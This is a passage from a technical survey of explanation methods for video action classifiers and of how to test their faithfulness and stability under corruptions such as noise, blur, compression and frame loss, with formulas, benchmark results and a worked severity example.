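$$(M \otimes X)_t = M_t \odot X_t + (1 - M_t) \odot (k * X_t)$$

where $k * X_t$ is a blurred copy of the frame. For a chosen share $v$ of the clip, such as 10%, STEP minimises

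$$\lambda_1 L_S^v(M) + \lambda_2 L_K^v(M) - \Phi_c(M \otimes X)$$

Here $\Phi_c$ is the probability of class $c$. The area term is

$$L_S^v(M) = \lVert \mathrm{vecsort}(M) - r_v \rVert^2$$

The area term sorts the mask's values from high to low and compares them with a template $r_v$, in which a share $v$ of the entries are ones and the rest are zeros. This pushes the mask towards keeping exactly that share. The smoothness term, $L_K^v(M) = L_S^{\beta v}(M * K)$, averages the mask over a small ellipsoid $K$ that spans several frames, then applies the same comparison, with $\beta$ correcting for the change in size. Scattered pixels average out to low values, so the term favours kept regions that are connected in space and from frame to frame.

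Without the smoothness term, some frames got large regions and others almost nothing. An unconstrained search can also find scattered pixels that trigger the class even though the model doesn't rely on them in the real clip.

Li and colleagues scored the maps by insertion. They began with a featureless clip, restored pixels from most to least important, and averaged the class probability along the way, so a higher score is better. On UCF101-24, a set of 24 human actions, an ellipsoid eight frames long raised STEP's score on R(2+1)D from 0.761 to 0.805. On a network that processes frames one after another, the score rose only from 0.566 to 0.575. On UCF101-24 with R(2+1)D, STEP also beat nine other methods, the best of which scored 0.75.

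The ranking changed on SSv2, where movement matters more. On R(2+1)D, Grad-CAM scored 0.54 and XRAI 0.50, compared with 0.39 for STEP, although the first two methods barely distinguished one frame from another. Li and colleagues suggest that 3D networks may depend on regions that continue through time. They also note that smooth maps score well on insertion because they restore connected blocks, so the scoring may explain part of the result.

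At a fixed $v$, STEP's mask can move when the clip gets darker, but it can't show that the model now needs more of the picture. This is because the area term penalises a mask for being too large as well as too small, as Vasu and colleagues note of this kind of term. To find out how much of the picture the model needs, a tester has to find the smallest $v$ that keeps the probability above a set level.

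### Adding noise inside the network

Information-bottleneck attribution hides information in an intermediate layer instead of in the clip. Solopova, Schmidt and Kolossa (2025), in *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences*, adapted it to classifiers that detect deepfakes. The method mixes the layer's output $R$ with random noise $\epsilon$ of matching mean and spread:

$$Z = \lambda R + (1 - \lambda)\,\epsilon$$

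The method then adjusts $\lambda$, which has a separate value at each position, to minimise $\mathcal{L} + \beta I(R;Z)$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ rises as the prediction gets worse, and $I(R;Z)$ is the amount of information about $R$ that survives the noise, measured in bits. The map is bright where the method can't add noise without making the prediction worse.

Solopova and colleagues used one classifier that takes single pictures of faces and another that takes optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel moves between two frames. The maps for appearance and motion therefore come from different classifiers, so they don't show how a single model combines appearance and motion. They chose the layer for the noise mainly by which heatmaps looked clearest, which favours maps that look sensible whether or not they are faithful. They also scored how consistent the maps are from frame to frame.

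Blur would affect the two classifiers differently because it can distort the flow estimate that the motion classifier takes as input. A change in the motion map may then correctly reflect the change in that input.

### Which frames are enough

Some explanations pick out whole frames. Wijayasingha (2026), in *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding*, looks for small sets of frames that preserve the prediction without the others. If $V$ is the full clip and $V_S$ is the clip with only the frames in $S$ kept, the set is sufficient when

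$$\frac{\Phi_c(V) - \Phi_c(V_S)}{\Phi_c(V)} \le \tau$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, the class probability may fall by at most a tenth.

The search starts with every frame. It tries removing each one, drops the frame whose removal leaves the probability highest, and repeats until none remain. It then restores frames in reverse order until the restored set is sufficient, sets those frames aside, and looks for another sufficient set among the rest. The model still needs a clip of normal length, so the search replaces each missing frame with a copy of the nearest earlier frame it kept, or the nearest later one if it kept none earlier. On both datasets in the study, filling gaps with copies changed the model's output less than filling them with black or average frames.

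A 16-frame clip takes 135 model runs, the number needed for one full pass (16 + 15 + … + 2). Looking for further sets takes more runs.

Sufficient sets can show whether a model needs movement, because a clip filled from a single frame is a still picture. On UCF101, a dataset of 101 human actions, the network MC3-18 needed an average of 1.1 of its 16 frames at $\tau = 0.1$. TimeSformer, a transformer that takes eight frames, needed 2.8 on SSv2. As with SEAMS masks, evidence outside the set may also matter, so the low average doesn't prove that MC3-18 ignores movement in the full clip.

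The sets can also explain mistakes. In one SSv2 clip, a person pretends to put something into a backpack, but the model V-JEPA 2 predicted "stuffing something into something". The sets for that wrong label came mostly from the early frames. A set for the correct label included frame 11, in which the person takes the object back out. With only that set visible, the probability of the correct label rose from 0.09 to 0.91. Dropping frame 11 could remove this evidence.

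Wijayasingha also compared frame rankings by adding frames from most to least important. On V-JEPA 2, the new method scored 0.783, while Grad-CAM scored 0.511, below the 0.572 for random order. The new method leads partly because its search ranks frames by the same class probability that the score measures. The table of how well each method's frames preserve the prediction has identical rows for the two SSv2 models, which is probably a copying error.

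Replacing a removed frame with a copy of the one before it can hide the importance of frozen frames. If frame 9 is already a copy of frame 8, replacing it changes nothing, so frame 9 looks unimportant even if its content was decisive. A tester should therefore record which frames are copies before reading the results.

### Concepts for movement

Lee and colleagues argue that a heatmap over a footballer and a ball doesn't show whether the model relied on the kick, the ball's path or the setting. Their method, TraCE, therefore explains predictions with three groups of concepts: trajectories, objects and scenes. To find the trajectories, it follows pixels through short training clips using optical flow, keeps the 5% of foreground paths with the most movement, and groups similar ones. It gets the object and scene concepts from a model that describes video in words.

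A learned layer then scores each concept from the features of a fixed video network, and a simple linear classifier predicts the action from those scores. A concept's contribution to the predicted class is its score times its weight. Because the predictions are made from the concepts, TraCE explains this new classifier and not the original one. Its accuracy averaged 90.8% over four action datasets, compared with 91.8% for a classifier without concepts.

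Lee and colleagues tested whether the trajectory concepts encode direction, using 572 clips with movement to the left, right, up or down. When they played clips backwards, the classifier predicted the reversed action 79.2% of the time. Removing concepts that matched the true direction reduced accuracy from 81.1% to 56.9%, whereas accuracy was 82.2% after they removed equally many concepts for the opposite direction. This is stronger evidence than a plausible-looking heatmap because changing the concepts changed the predictions as expected.

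Camera shake is still an open problem for TraCE. It correctly classified 98.5% of 65 clips in which the camera movement was itself the action, but Lee and colleagues say this doesn't show that it can ignore unwanted movement. They also warn that poor flow estimates can produce misleading concepts. That risk comes mainly from the training footage, because TraCE doesn't need to compute flow for test clips to explain its predictions. If a tester degrades only the test clips, errors would come from the video network or the concept layer.

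Concept-based explanations can also cover longer videos. In *Drop the Details, Get the Gist*, Yoshiyama, Wang and Nakashima (2026) cut cooking videos into overlapping six-second segments and score each segment against phrases such as "add vanilla". A classifier then processes the scores in time order. To measure a concept's importance, they set its score to zero in every segment. This shows whether the concept affected the classifier's output, but not at which points in the video it mattered.

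### Six removal methods on clean video

The broadest comparison of masking methods for video comes from Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues (2024), in *REVEX*. They divide any method that hides parts of a clip into seven steps:

1. Cut the clip into regions.
2. Decide how many regions to hide at once.
3. Decide how many masked copies to make.
4. Choose what replaces a hidden region.
5. Choose which model output to record.
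6. Turn the outputs into an importance number for each region.
7. Display the numbers.

The researchers adapted six explanation methods to video and made similar design choices for each where they could. All six fill hidden regions with blur, record the predicted score and display a heatmap. Four divide the clip into regions with SLIC, an algorithm that groups nearby pixels of similar colour, here both within and across frames. Video LOCO and Video UP adapt techniques that originally measured a feature's importance over a whole dataset.

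| Method | Regions | Each masked copy | Copies | Importance of a region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video LIME | about 200, by SLIC | hides many regions | 1,000 | weight in a linear fit |
| Video Kernel-SHAP | about 200, by SLIC | hides many regions | 1,000 | estimated Shapley value |
| Video RISE | 196, in a 4 × 7 × 7 grid | hides many regions | 1,000 | average score when visible |
| Video LOCO | about 200, by SLIC | hides one region | about 200 | change from the full clip |
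| Video UP | about 200, by SLIC | shows one region | about 200 | change from the fully blurred clip |
| Video SOS | 1,183, in a grid | hides one region | 1,183 | score when hidden |

Gaya-Morey and colleagues took 30 clips each from Kinetics-400, UCF101 and ETRI-Activity3D, a collection of daily activities filmed with fixed cameras. They explained the predictions of three networks, TimeSformer, TANet and TPN, using only clips that all three classified correctly. They also ran Grad-CAM, Saliency Tubes and two versions of adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis (AOSA), which hides patches that follow movement. They could not run Grad-CAM or Saliency Tubes on TimeSformer, although Lee and colleagues drew Grad-CAM maps from another video transformer.

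Deletion is the counterpart of insertion: it removes the most important pixels first, so a lower score is better. Average drop blurs each part of the clip more heavily the less important the map rates it, then measures the fall in the prediction, and again lower is better. For the 30 UCF101 clips, the study also compared the maps with boxes that people had drawn around the performers. The pointing game counts how often the map's highest point is inside the box, and overlap divides the area that the highlighted region and the box share by the area they cover together. These are averages over the three networks:

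| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Average drop | Pointing game | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video LIME | 0.171 | 0.781 | 21.2% | 30.0% | 16.8% |
| Video Kernel-SHAP | 0.225 | 0.716 | 27.9% | 27.8% | 16.1% |
| Video RISE | 0.208 | 0.720 | 3.3% | 35.6% | 15.8% |
| Video LOCO | 0.294 | 0.670 | 70.2% | 35.6% | 17.0% |
| Video UP | 0.445 | 0.528 | 72.3% | 25.6% | 15.8% |
| Video SOS | 0.339 | 0.601 | 35.0% | 40.0% | 12.3% |

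Video LIME had the best deletion and insertion scores on all three networks. Both scores relied on removing pixels with the same kind of blur that the six methods used to build their maps, which may have given those methods an advantage over Grad-CAM and Saliency Tubes. Deletion is also less trustworthy than insertion. Li and colleagues found that deleting small, scattered pieces can ruin a prediction even when the pieces are unimportant, so a random map can score better than Grad-CAM.

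Video RISE probably leads on average drop partly because of how the score works. The score seems more likely to favour dense maps, although Gaya-Morey and colleagues suspect that it favours sparse ones. RISE gives a positive number even to regions that don't affect the model's output, as in the two-pixel example, where a pixel with no effect got 0.75. So unless the software rescales the map first, average drop blurs very little of the clip.

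The best result in the pointing game was 53% (16 hits in 30 clips), for Video SOS on TPN, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 70%. Overlap stayed below 20% for every method and network. Low location scores don't make these maps wrong. For a clip of cricket bowling, for example, several methods highlighted the wicket, which is outside the box around the bowler.

All of these results are for clean video. They don't show whether Video LIME would keep its lead on dark video, or whether any of the six maps would stay the same if the video were compressed.

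### How to cut up a 16-frame clip

The choice of regions affects how many model runs a test needs and what it can detect. For example, each frame of a 16-frame clip at 224 by 224 pixels can be divided into a 7 by 7 grid of 32-pixel squares. Treating each square in each frame as a separate region gives 49 × 16 = 784 regions. Hiding them one at a time takes 785 model runs, including one for the full clip.

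The alternative is to divide only the first frame into 49 squares and track them through the clip with optical flow, as AOSA does with its patches. This takes 50 runs, plus 15 flow estimates between neighbouring frames. Testing one clip clean and under Schiappa and colleagues' 18 corruptions, each at five severities, takes 71,435 runs if every frame is divided separately and 4,550 if the squares are tracked.

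Carrying each region through the whole clip takes less computation and can also give a clearer answer about objects. If the tester hides the jug in frame 8 only, frames 7 and 9 still show it, and the score may hardly change. All 784 regions could then get values near zero even though the model relies on the jug. Hiding the jug throughout the clip avoids this problem, but each region then has the same importance in every frame, so the map can't show when the jug mattered. Gaya-Morey and colleagues add that carried regions fail when the video cuts to another shot or when someone enters after the first frame. In their averages, Video SOS, which hides blocks fixed in space and time, did better than AOSA on deletion (0.34 against 0.40) but worse on average drop (35% against 26%).

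None of these studies tested either way of dividing the video on degraded footage, so what follows is inferred from how the methods work. Camera shake moves the jug across the borders of a fixed grid. A 10-pixel shift can split it between two squares, which changes the importance values even if the model still relies on the jug. Alignment, which moves the map by the same shift as the picture, only partly corrects this because the squares now contain different things. Regions that follow the jug avoid the problem as long as the flow is accurate. But shake also causes blur, and flow errors can build up. An error of one pixel per step in the same direction reaches 15 pixels by the last frame, almost half the width of a square.

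The effect of a dropped frame depends on how the player handles it. If the player repeats frame 8 in place of frame 9, the per-frame cut contains the same evidence twice. Hiding one copy leaves the other visible, so both may lose importance. If the player skips frame 9 instead, every later frame moves one position earlier, and the tester has to match frames by their original times before comparing maps. Regions that follow objects are less sensitive to small gaps, but a fast-moving jug may jump too far for optical flow to track, so its region is left behind on the counter. Even with perfect tracking, a single score for the whole clip could stay the same after the decisive frame was dropped.

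SLIC or optical flow may draw different regions on the degraded clip, and that alone will change the map. Noise, darkness and compression don't move the picture, so a tester can avoid this by computing the regions once on the clean clip and reusing them at every severity. Artificial shake does move the picture, but the tester knows the exact shift in each frame and can move the clean regions by that amount without estimating flow.

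## Choosing the footage, the corruptions and their severities

The choice of footage limits what a test can detect, since freezing or shuffling frames affects results much more on SSv2 than on Kinetics. Kinetics clips last 6 to 10 seconds, and a single frame often shows enough of the scene to identify the action, as when a pool suggests swimming. SSv2 clips last 3 to 5 seconds and have less background, so a model has to follow the movement. An explanation method that ignores time could do well on Kinetics simply because the model ignores time too. Running the same test on both datasets shows how far the result depends on movement.

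First-person video, such as the kitchen recordings in EPIC-KITCHENS, already contains shake, motion blur and occlusion before any corruption is added, because the camera turns with the wearer's head and the hands often cover the object. Adding a little more motion blur may therefore change almost nothing. Results don't carry over easily between such footage and video from a fixed camera above a counter.

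"Clean" web video is already compressed. Kinetics clips come from YouTube, so adding H.264 compression compresses them at least a second time. If the first encoder already removed fine texture, such as that of water, the explanation will look stable only because the second encoder had no such texture left to remove. Shrinking high-resolution footage averages away many of the old artefacts, and recording new footage avoids most of them. Testers should report the codec, resolution and bit rate of their source clips, and store the corrupted clips losslessly, because saving noisy frames as an ordinary MP4 adds compression to the noise condition.

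Some footage needs no artificial corruption. Schiappa and colleagues collected UCF101-DS, a set of 4,708 real clips showing 47 of the actions in UCF101 under 63 kinds of unusual conditions, or about 75 clips per condition. The conditions fall into 15 categories, which include lighting and occlusion but also visual style, scenery and the actors' age, so only part of the set is poorly recorded. The two models they tested generally weren't robust to these conditions.

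UCF101-DS has no clean versions of its clips, so a tester can't measure how much the degradation changed an explanation. It is more useful for checking whether a faithfulness result from artificial corruptions also holds on real footage. Studies of still images give mixed evidence on whether such results carry over. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* cites one study in which robustness to artificial corruptions didn't imply robustness to natural changes, and another in which training against artificial corruptions did help with real blurry photographs. Filming the same scene with a good and a bad camera side by side would provide pairs of clean and naturally degraded clips, though the two views would need to be aligned.

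### How the video benchmarks work

The 2021 benchmark includes two datasets, Mini Kinetics-C, which uses 200 randomly chosen Kinetics classes, and Mini SSV2-C, which uses 87 of the 174 SSv2 classes. Each validation clip has 60 corrupted copies, one for each of the 12 corruptions at each of five severities. Seven of the corruptions imitate problems during filming: shot noise (the graininess of low light), motion blur, fog, rain, and changes in contrast, brightness and saturation. The other five imitate problems after filming: two modes of H.265 compression, bit errors, lost packets and a changed frame rate.

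If $A_{c,s}$ is a model's accuracy under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and $A_0$ is its accuracy on clean clips, the two scores are

$$\mathrm{mPC} = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} A_{c,s}, \qquad \mathrm{rPC} = \frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{A_0}$$

The first is the average accuracy on corrupted clips, and the second is the share of clean accuracy that survives. Schiappa and colleagues use a similar pair for their 90 perturbations, counting each corruption at each severity as one. With accuracies in percent, they define

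$$\gamma^a = 1 - \frac{A_0 - A_{c,s}}{100}, \qquad \gamma^r = 1 - \frac{A_0 - A_{c,s}}{A_0} = \frac{A_{c,s}}{A_0}$$

The absolute score $\gamma^a$ can make a weak model look more robust than it is. A fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% and a fall from 40% to 20% both give 0.80, although the second model lost half of its correct answers. The relative score $\gamma^r$ is 0.75 for the first model and 0.50 for the second.

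These are some of the relative scores that Schiappa and colleagues report, averaged over severities, for I3D, an older convolutional network, and TimeSformer, a transformer:

| Corruption | I3D, Kinetics | I3D, SSv2 | TimeSformer, Kinetics | TimeSformer, SSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Motion blur | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| MPEG-2 compression | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
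| Frozen frames | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Reversed order | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.46 |

The transformers were usually more robust than the convolutional networks, but there were exceptions on SSv2, where the small convolutional network X3D was more robust to noise than TimeSformer. On the 2021 benchmark, TimeSformer kept 86.9% of its clean accuracy on Mini Kinetics-C, more than any of the seven convolutional networks. Larger models were more robust on that benchmark, but Schiappa and colleagues found that X3D, with 3.8 million parameters, was about as robust as much larger convolutional networks.

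All of these models date from 2021 or earlier, so their scores are mostly of historical interest. Recent tests cover different tasks. In *CAM-VFD*, Elkhodary, Youssef and colleagues (2026) built a detector for AI-generated video that combines a motion model, VideoMAE, with separate models for appearance and depth. On the hardest set of fakes, its accuracy fell from 90.2% to 83.9% under heavy compression and to 76.7% under strong motion blur. They attribute the larger fall to VideoMAE's sensitivity to blurred motion, which the single-frame models only partly offset.

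*DISTRACT* (Zlotnikov and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested whether a written description of an object affects what five video trackers follow, and whether this changes as the picture gets worse. Each tracker is a model that follows one object through a video, and here it also receives the description. For JointNLT, an older tracker, the description had nine clear effects on clean video, and four of them shrank significantly under at least one corruption. For Molmo2, a recent vision-language model, none of the five clear effects did, although the researchers warn that this doesn't prove the effects stayed the same. So corruption can change how much a model relies on one of its inputs.

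A tester can reuse the corruptions from these benchmarks. But the benchmarks evaluate predictions, so a corruption that has little effect on predictions may still have a large effect on explanations.

### Formulas for the common corruptions

In the formulas below, $x_t$ is frame $t$ with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and $x'_t$ is the corrupted frame.

**Gaussian noise** adds a random number to every value:

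$$x'_t = \mathrm{clip}(x_t + \sigma\,\eta_t,\ 0,\ 1)$$

Each entry of $\eta_t$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise, and clipping keeps the result in range.

**Defocus blur** replaces each pixel with the average over a disc of radius $r$ around it. **Motion blur** averages along a line of $L$ pixels in a direction $d$:

$$x'_t(p) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=-(L-1)/2}^{(L-1)/2} x_t(p + k\,d), \qquad L \text{ odd}$$

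The sum must be centred on the pixel $p$. If it runs from 0 to $L-1$, the blur also shifts the image, by 10 pixels when $L = 21$, and the explanation map will seem to have drifted. This formula blurs the whole frame equally, which suits a shaking camera. For a fast hand in front of a still counter, averaging neighbouring frames of high-speed footage is more realistic.

**Darkening** should reduce the light and not just the stored pixel values. Video files store brightness on a curve, roughly the light raised to the power 1/2.2, so cutting the light to a share $\alpha$ gives

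$$x'_t = \alpha^{1/2.2}\,x_t$$

Cutting the light to a quarter leaves stored pixel values at 53% of what they were. Real dark footage is also grainier because fewer photons reach the sensor. A photon count varies randomly by about its square root, so a spot that collects 400 photons varies by 20, or 5%. At a quarter of the light, it collects 100 and varies by 10, or 10%. A realistic night test needs both the dimming and the extra grain. Testers who take a "brightness" corruption from an existing library should check its direction, since some libraries make the picture brighter.

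**H.264 compression** has a quality setting called the constant rate factor, or CRF. In x264, the most common H.264 encoder, CRF runs from 0 to 51 for ordinary 8-bit video. The default is 23, and higher numbers mean worse quality. Adding 6 roughly doubles how coarsely the encoder rounds off detail, so CRF 35 is about four times as coarse as CRF 23. The encoder varies the rounding within a clip and tends to round more coarsely where there is fast movement, which can be where the action is. H.265 encoders use a similar scale, but the same number gives a different quality, so a tester should name the encoder along with the CRF.

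Frozen frames repeat the last frame that arrived, so $x'_t = x_{\tau(t)}$, where $\tau(t)$ is the index of the latest frame received at or before $t$. Shuffling puts the frames in a random order $\pi$, often only within short segments, so $x'_t = x_{\pi(t)}$. Lost packets are harder to imitate because compressed video builds later frames from earlier ones, so damage spreads. The tester has to damage the compressed file and then decode it.

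Shuffling can easily fail to change the order of the frames a model receives. Schiappa and colleagues shuffled frames within segments of 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 frames, but on Kinetics TimeSformer samples only one frame in 32. Two frames that are 32 apart always fall in different segments of 32 or fewer, so if the shuffle comes before the sampling, four of the five severities can't change the order of the sampled frames. TimeSformer's score of 0.95 for shuffling is therefore weak evidence that it ignores order. Its score of 0.96 for reversal is much better evidence, because reversal does change the order. It's worth printing the frame numbers that reach the model before running a shuffle or freeze test.

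Published parameters differ so much that the word "severe" has little meaning without them:

| Corruption | Zlotnikov and Ben-Shahar, severity 1 to 5 | Elkhodary and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma$ | 0.12, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 1.5 | 0.03, 0.1 |
| Gaussian blur, width | 0.4%, 0.8%, 1.6%, 3.2%, 6.4% of the frame's shorter side | 1, 2 |
| Defocus, radius | not used | 3, 7 |
| Motion blur, length | not used | 7, 21 |
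| Compression | JPEG quality 15, 10, 7, 3, 1 | CRF 18, 28, 32 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in both studies, the strongest Gaussian noise in one is weaker than the mildest in the other.

A corruption's severity can also depend on resolution. A blur width of 0.4% of the shorter side is 4.3 pixels in a 1080-pixel-high video, and about 0.9 pixels once the software shrinks the frame to 224 pixels for the model. Blur set this way has the same effect on the model whatever the original resolution. Noise, however, weakens when the frame shrinks. Shrinking from 1080 to 224 pixels averages about 23 pixels into one, which cuts independent noise by a factor of 4.8, so $\sigma = 0.12$ in the original becomes about 0.025 at the model's input. The same noise added after shrinking would be almost five times as strong. Adding corruptions at the original resolution is more realistic, but then the report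 should state both resolutions.

### Should the noise change from frame to frame?

Noise can be fresh in every frame, so that the video flickers, or fixed, so that it looks like dirt on the lens. The two look identical in a single frame but affect a video model differently. When nothing in the scene moves, fresh noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ gives the difference between neighbouring frames a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, which a model may mistake for movement, whereas fixed noise adds no difference. But a model that averages 16 frames reduces fresh noise to $\sigma/4$ and leaves fixed noise at full strength. Real sensors produce both, although most of the grain in low light is fresh.

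There is some evidence that false movement matters. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* reports that training a 3D network on clips with random Gaussian noise in each frame lowered its accuracy on 10 of the 12 corruptions, whereas similar training usually helps image classifiers. The paper suggests that the noise added misleading information about time, but this remains a guess because it made no comparison with noise that stayed the same from frame to frame.

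The rotation results from Schiappa and colleagues support the same conclusion. On SSv2, I3D kept 74% of its accuracy when every frame had the same tilt, but only 30% when the angle changed at random from frame to frame. On Kinetics the order reversed, with I3D keeping 65% under the constant tilt and 93% under the changing one. TimeSformer handled both about equally well on SSv2, so the effect also depends on the model.

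A separate choice is whether to draw new noise at each severity. Zlotnikov and Ben-Shahar draw one noise field $\eta_t$ for each frame, using a random seed computed from the video and the frame number, and reuse it at every severity:

$$x'_{t,s} = \mathrm{clip}(x_t + \sigma_s\,\eta_t,\ 0,\ 1)$$

Each frame has its own noise field, so the noise still flickers. But only $\sigma_s$ changes between severity 2 and severity 3, so a tester who uses this design for explanations can attribute a change in the map to the noise strength rather than to a new random pattern. The drawback is that one unlucky field can affect the results at every severity. Repeating the full set of severities with a few different fields shows how much the results depend on the random draw.

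### Blur comes before noise, and compression comes last

A tester who combines corruptions should apply them in the order they arise in real video: darkening, blur, noise, compression, then lost or frozen frames. An out-of-focus lens or movement during the exposure blurs the image before the sensor adds noise. The encoder then compresses the noisy picture, and any packet loss happens after that.

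Applying the corruptions in the wrong order changes the test. If the tester adds noise before motion blur, a 9-pixel blur averages nine independent noise values and cuts the noise to a third of its strength. Compressing the video after adding noise removes some of the grain and uses much of the available data to encode the rest, leaving less for the scene. If the tester compresses first, the grain stays intact, and the result is a kind of video that few cameras would record.

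Zlotnikov and Ben-Shahar never combine corruptions, which makes their results easier to interpret. For an explanation test, it seems sensible to run each corruption alone and then add one realistic combination. For the kitchen camera at night, that could be a quarter of the light, longer motion blur, photon noise and CRF 35 compression. If the map changes under the combination, the separate runs show whether any one of those corruptions is enough to change it.

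### What severity 3 should mean

The simplest approach is to fix the parameters in advance and use them for every model and clip. Anyone can repeat the test, and every model gets the same footage. But severity 3 for noise may then be far worse than severity 3 for blur. Zlotnikov and Ben-Shahar make no claim that their levels match across corruptions, and they measured how different they are, using one frame from each of 10 videos. One of their measures, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), comes from the average squared difference between the clean and corrupted pixel values:

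$$\mathrm{PSNR} = -10\log_{10}\big(\text{mean squared difference}\big)$$

Higher values mean the picture is closer to the original. The other measure, SSIM, compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical pictures. At severity 5, SSIM was between 0.70 and 0.73 for blur, pixelation and compression, but 0.02 for noise. Noise with $\sigma = 1.5$ turns about 74% of mid-grey values fully black or fully white. Because the same severity level degrades the picture much more with noise than with blur, results at these levels can't show that an explanation method handles blur better than noise.

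A second approach is to choose parameters that cause equal drops in accuracy. This makes it fairer to compare corruptions, because each one is about equally hard for the model. A tester can also set the strength clip by clip, raising it until the class probability has fallen by a set amount. But a robust model is then tested on more degraded footage than a fragile one, so the results don't show which model's explanations would hold up better on footage from the same camera. Setting severity by accuracy also hides cases in which a corruption changes what the model relies on without lowering accuracy.

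The remaining option is to aim for equal visible change, measured by SSIM, PSNR or human ratings. This suits a question like "how bad can the picture look before the map becomes useless?" SSIM and PSNR only roughly match human judgement, though. Noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ gives a PSNR of 21.9 dB. Multiplying every stored value by 0.84 gives the same PSNR for a frame whose root-mean-square pixel value is 0.5, but the noisy frame looks grainy while the scaled one looks only slightly dim.

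Fixed parameters are the best default for explanation tests, as long as the tester also reports accuracy and SSIM at each severity level so that readers can match the levels themselves.

### A worked ladder for noise

Suppose the kitchen classifier gets 80% of clean clips right, and the tester adds noise at the model's input resolution, doubling it at each severity. The PSNR values follow from the formula if we ignore clipping, and the accuracies are invented.

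| Severity | $\sigma$ | PSNR | Accuracy | Share of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no difference | 80% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 34.0 dB | 79% | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 28.0 dB | 76% | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 21.9 dB | 68% | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 15.9 dB | 48% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 9.9 dB | 16% | 0.20 |

Each doubling lowers the PSNR by the same 6 dB, but the model loses 1 point of accuracy at the first step and 32 at the last. Average accuracy over the five severities is 57.4%, so $\gamma^r$ is 0.72. That average describes none of the levels well, which is a good reason to report each one separately.

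The tester could instead aim for equal drops in accuracy, to 72%, 64%, 56%, 48% and 40%. Interpolating between the rows, with $\sigma$ on a logarithmic scale, gives noise levels of about 0.057, 0.092, 0.121, 0.160 and 0.190. These levels skip the mild noise at which accuracy hardly changes. This weakens an explanation test, because a changed map is hardest to attribute to a failing model when the noise is mild. The tester should choose the noise levels on a separate set of clips, so that the clips in the test don't influence their own severity.

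Choosing severities also means deciding whether to include the highest level. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of removing a concept, such as a type of noise, from what an image model has encoded. It used ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 19 corruptions at five severities, but left out severity 5 because it often obscures the object. For CLIP, one of the three models tested, Gaussian noise visibly reduced accuracy from severity 3 and shot noise from severity 4, so both effects could be measured without severity 5.

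That rule may be too strict for video, because a clip can be readable even if one of its frames isn't. On Mini Kinetics-C, bit errors and lost packets made some frames unrecognisable to people, but a small 3D network still correctly classified 55.8% of clips with bit errors and 59.3% of clips with lost packets, compared with 66.2% of clean clips. A better check is to show people the whole corrupted clip and find the severity at which they can no longer name the action. Above that severity, it is no longer reasonable to expect a map to highlight the jug, so location scoring can't continue. A faithfulness test can continue up to severity 5, because the model still based its output on something.

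## Separating a changed explanation from a changed prediction

When a kitchen video gets darker and the classifier's answer changes from "pouring water" to "washing a glass", a change in the explanation map may also be correct. Averaging such cases with those where the answer stays the same can make an explanation method look less stable than it is.

Suppose that, for each of two models, the average similarity between explanation maps is 0.80 when the predicted class stays the same and 0.30 when it changes. Out of 1,000 noisy clips, the first model changes its prediction on 100 and the second on 400. Average similarity is then 0.75 for the first model and 0.60 for the second. The second model's explanations look much less stable, although the explanation method was equally steady on both models when the class stayed the same.

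A tester can separate a changed explanation from a changed prediction by keeping only the pairs of original and degraded clips with the same predicted class, by explaining the original clip's predicted class in both clips, or by dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the prediction.

### Keeping only pairs with the same class

For a set of clips $D$ and a corruption $\tau$, the tester keeps

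$$D_\tau = \{x \in D : \arg\max f(x) = \arg\max f(\tau(x))\}$$

and reports retention, $|D_\tau|/|D|$, which is the share of clips that pass this filter.

*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) requires the predicted class to stay the same in all its stability scores. Quantus, an open-source toolkit for scoring explanations, has a setting that voids a score if the predicted class changes. The setting is on by default for one stability score, Relative Input Stability, but off for another, Max-Sensitivity. Two testers who both use the default settings may therefore differ in whether they excluded cases where the prediction changed.

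The filter does not always remove the pairs with the least stable maps. Quantus' *Tutorial Handle Changes In Predictions* applies Integrated Gradients to 32 photographs with slight random changes. It prints the scores for 20 of them, and the filter voids 8. The maps for those 8 had changed by 0.0047 on average, compared with 0.0074 for the 12 that remained, so filtering made the explanations look less stable. This is a software demonstration with one network, and filtering may well have the opposite effect elsewhere.

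A model can also keep the same top answer while its probabilities change a lot. If the probability of "pouring water" falls from 0.95 to 0.35 and "washing a glass" rises to 0.33, the clip still passes the filter. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar mention a stricter filter that would also limit the change in confidence, but they didn't test it.

Even if a model's confidence stays steady, it may be using different evidence. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small network to separate two classes of points arranged in circles, then moved some points slightly. All the moved points kept their predicted class, but the network's internal representations of some of them now resembled those of points in the other class.

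### Explaining the original class throughout

The tester can instead request the map for "pouring water" on both clips, whatever the model predicts for the dark one. The Max-Sensitivity code in attribench, a Python library for testing attribution methods, already works this way. It computes the maps for noisy images using the labels of the original images. Another library, tint, has a similar score that takes a fixed class as an input.

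The main advantage is that no clip drops out, so the tester can follow the same clips through every severity. But the map shows which parts of the clip support pouring, which doesn't explain why the model predicted washing. To explain that prediction, the tester can map the difference between the washing and pouring scores. For plain gradients with their signs kept, and for Integrated Gradients with a fixed reference input, this is the washing map minus the pouring map.

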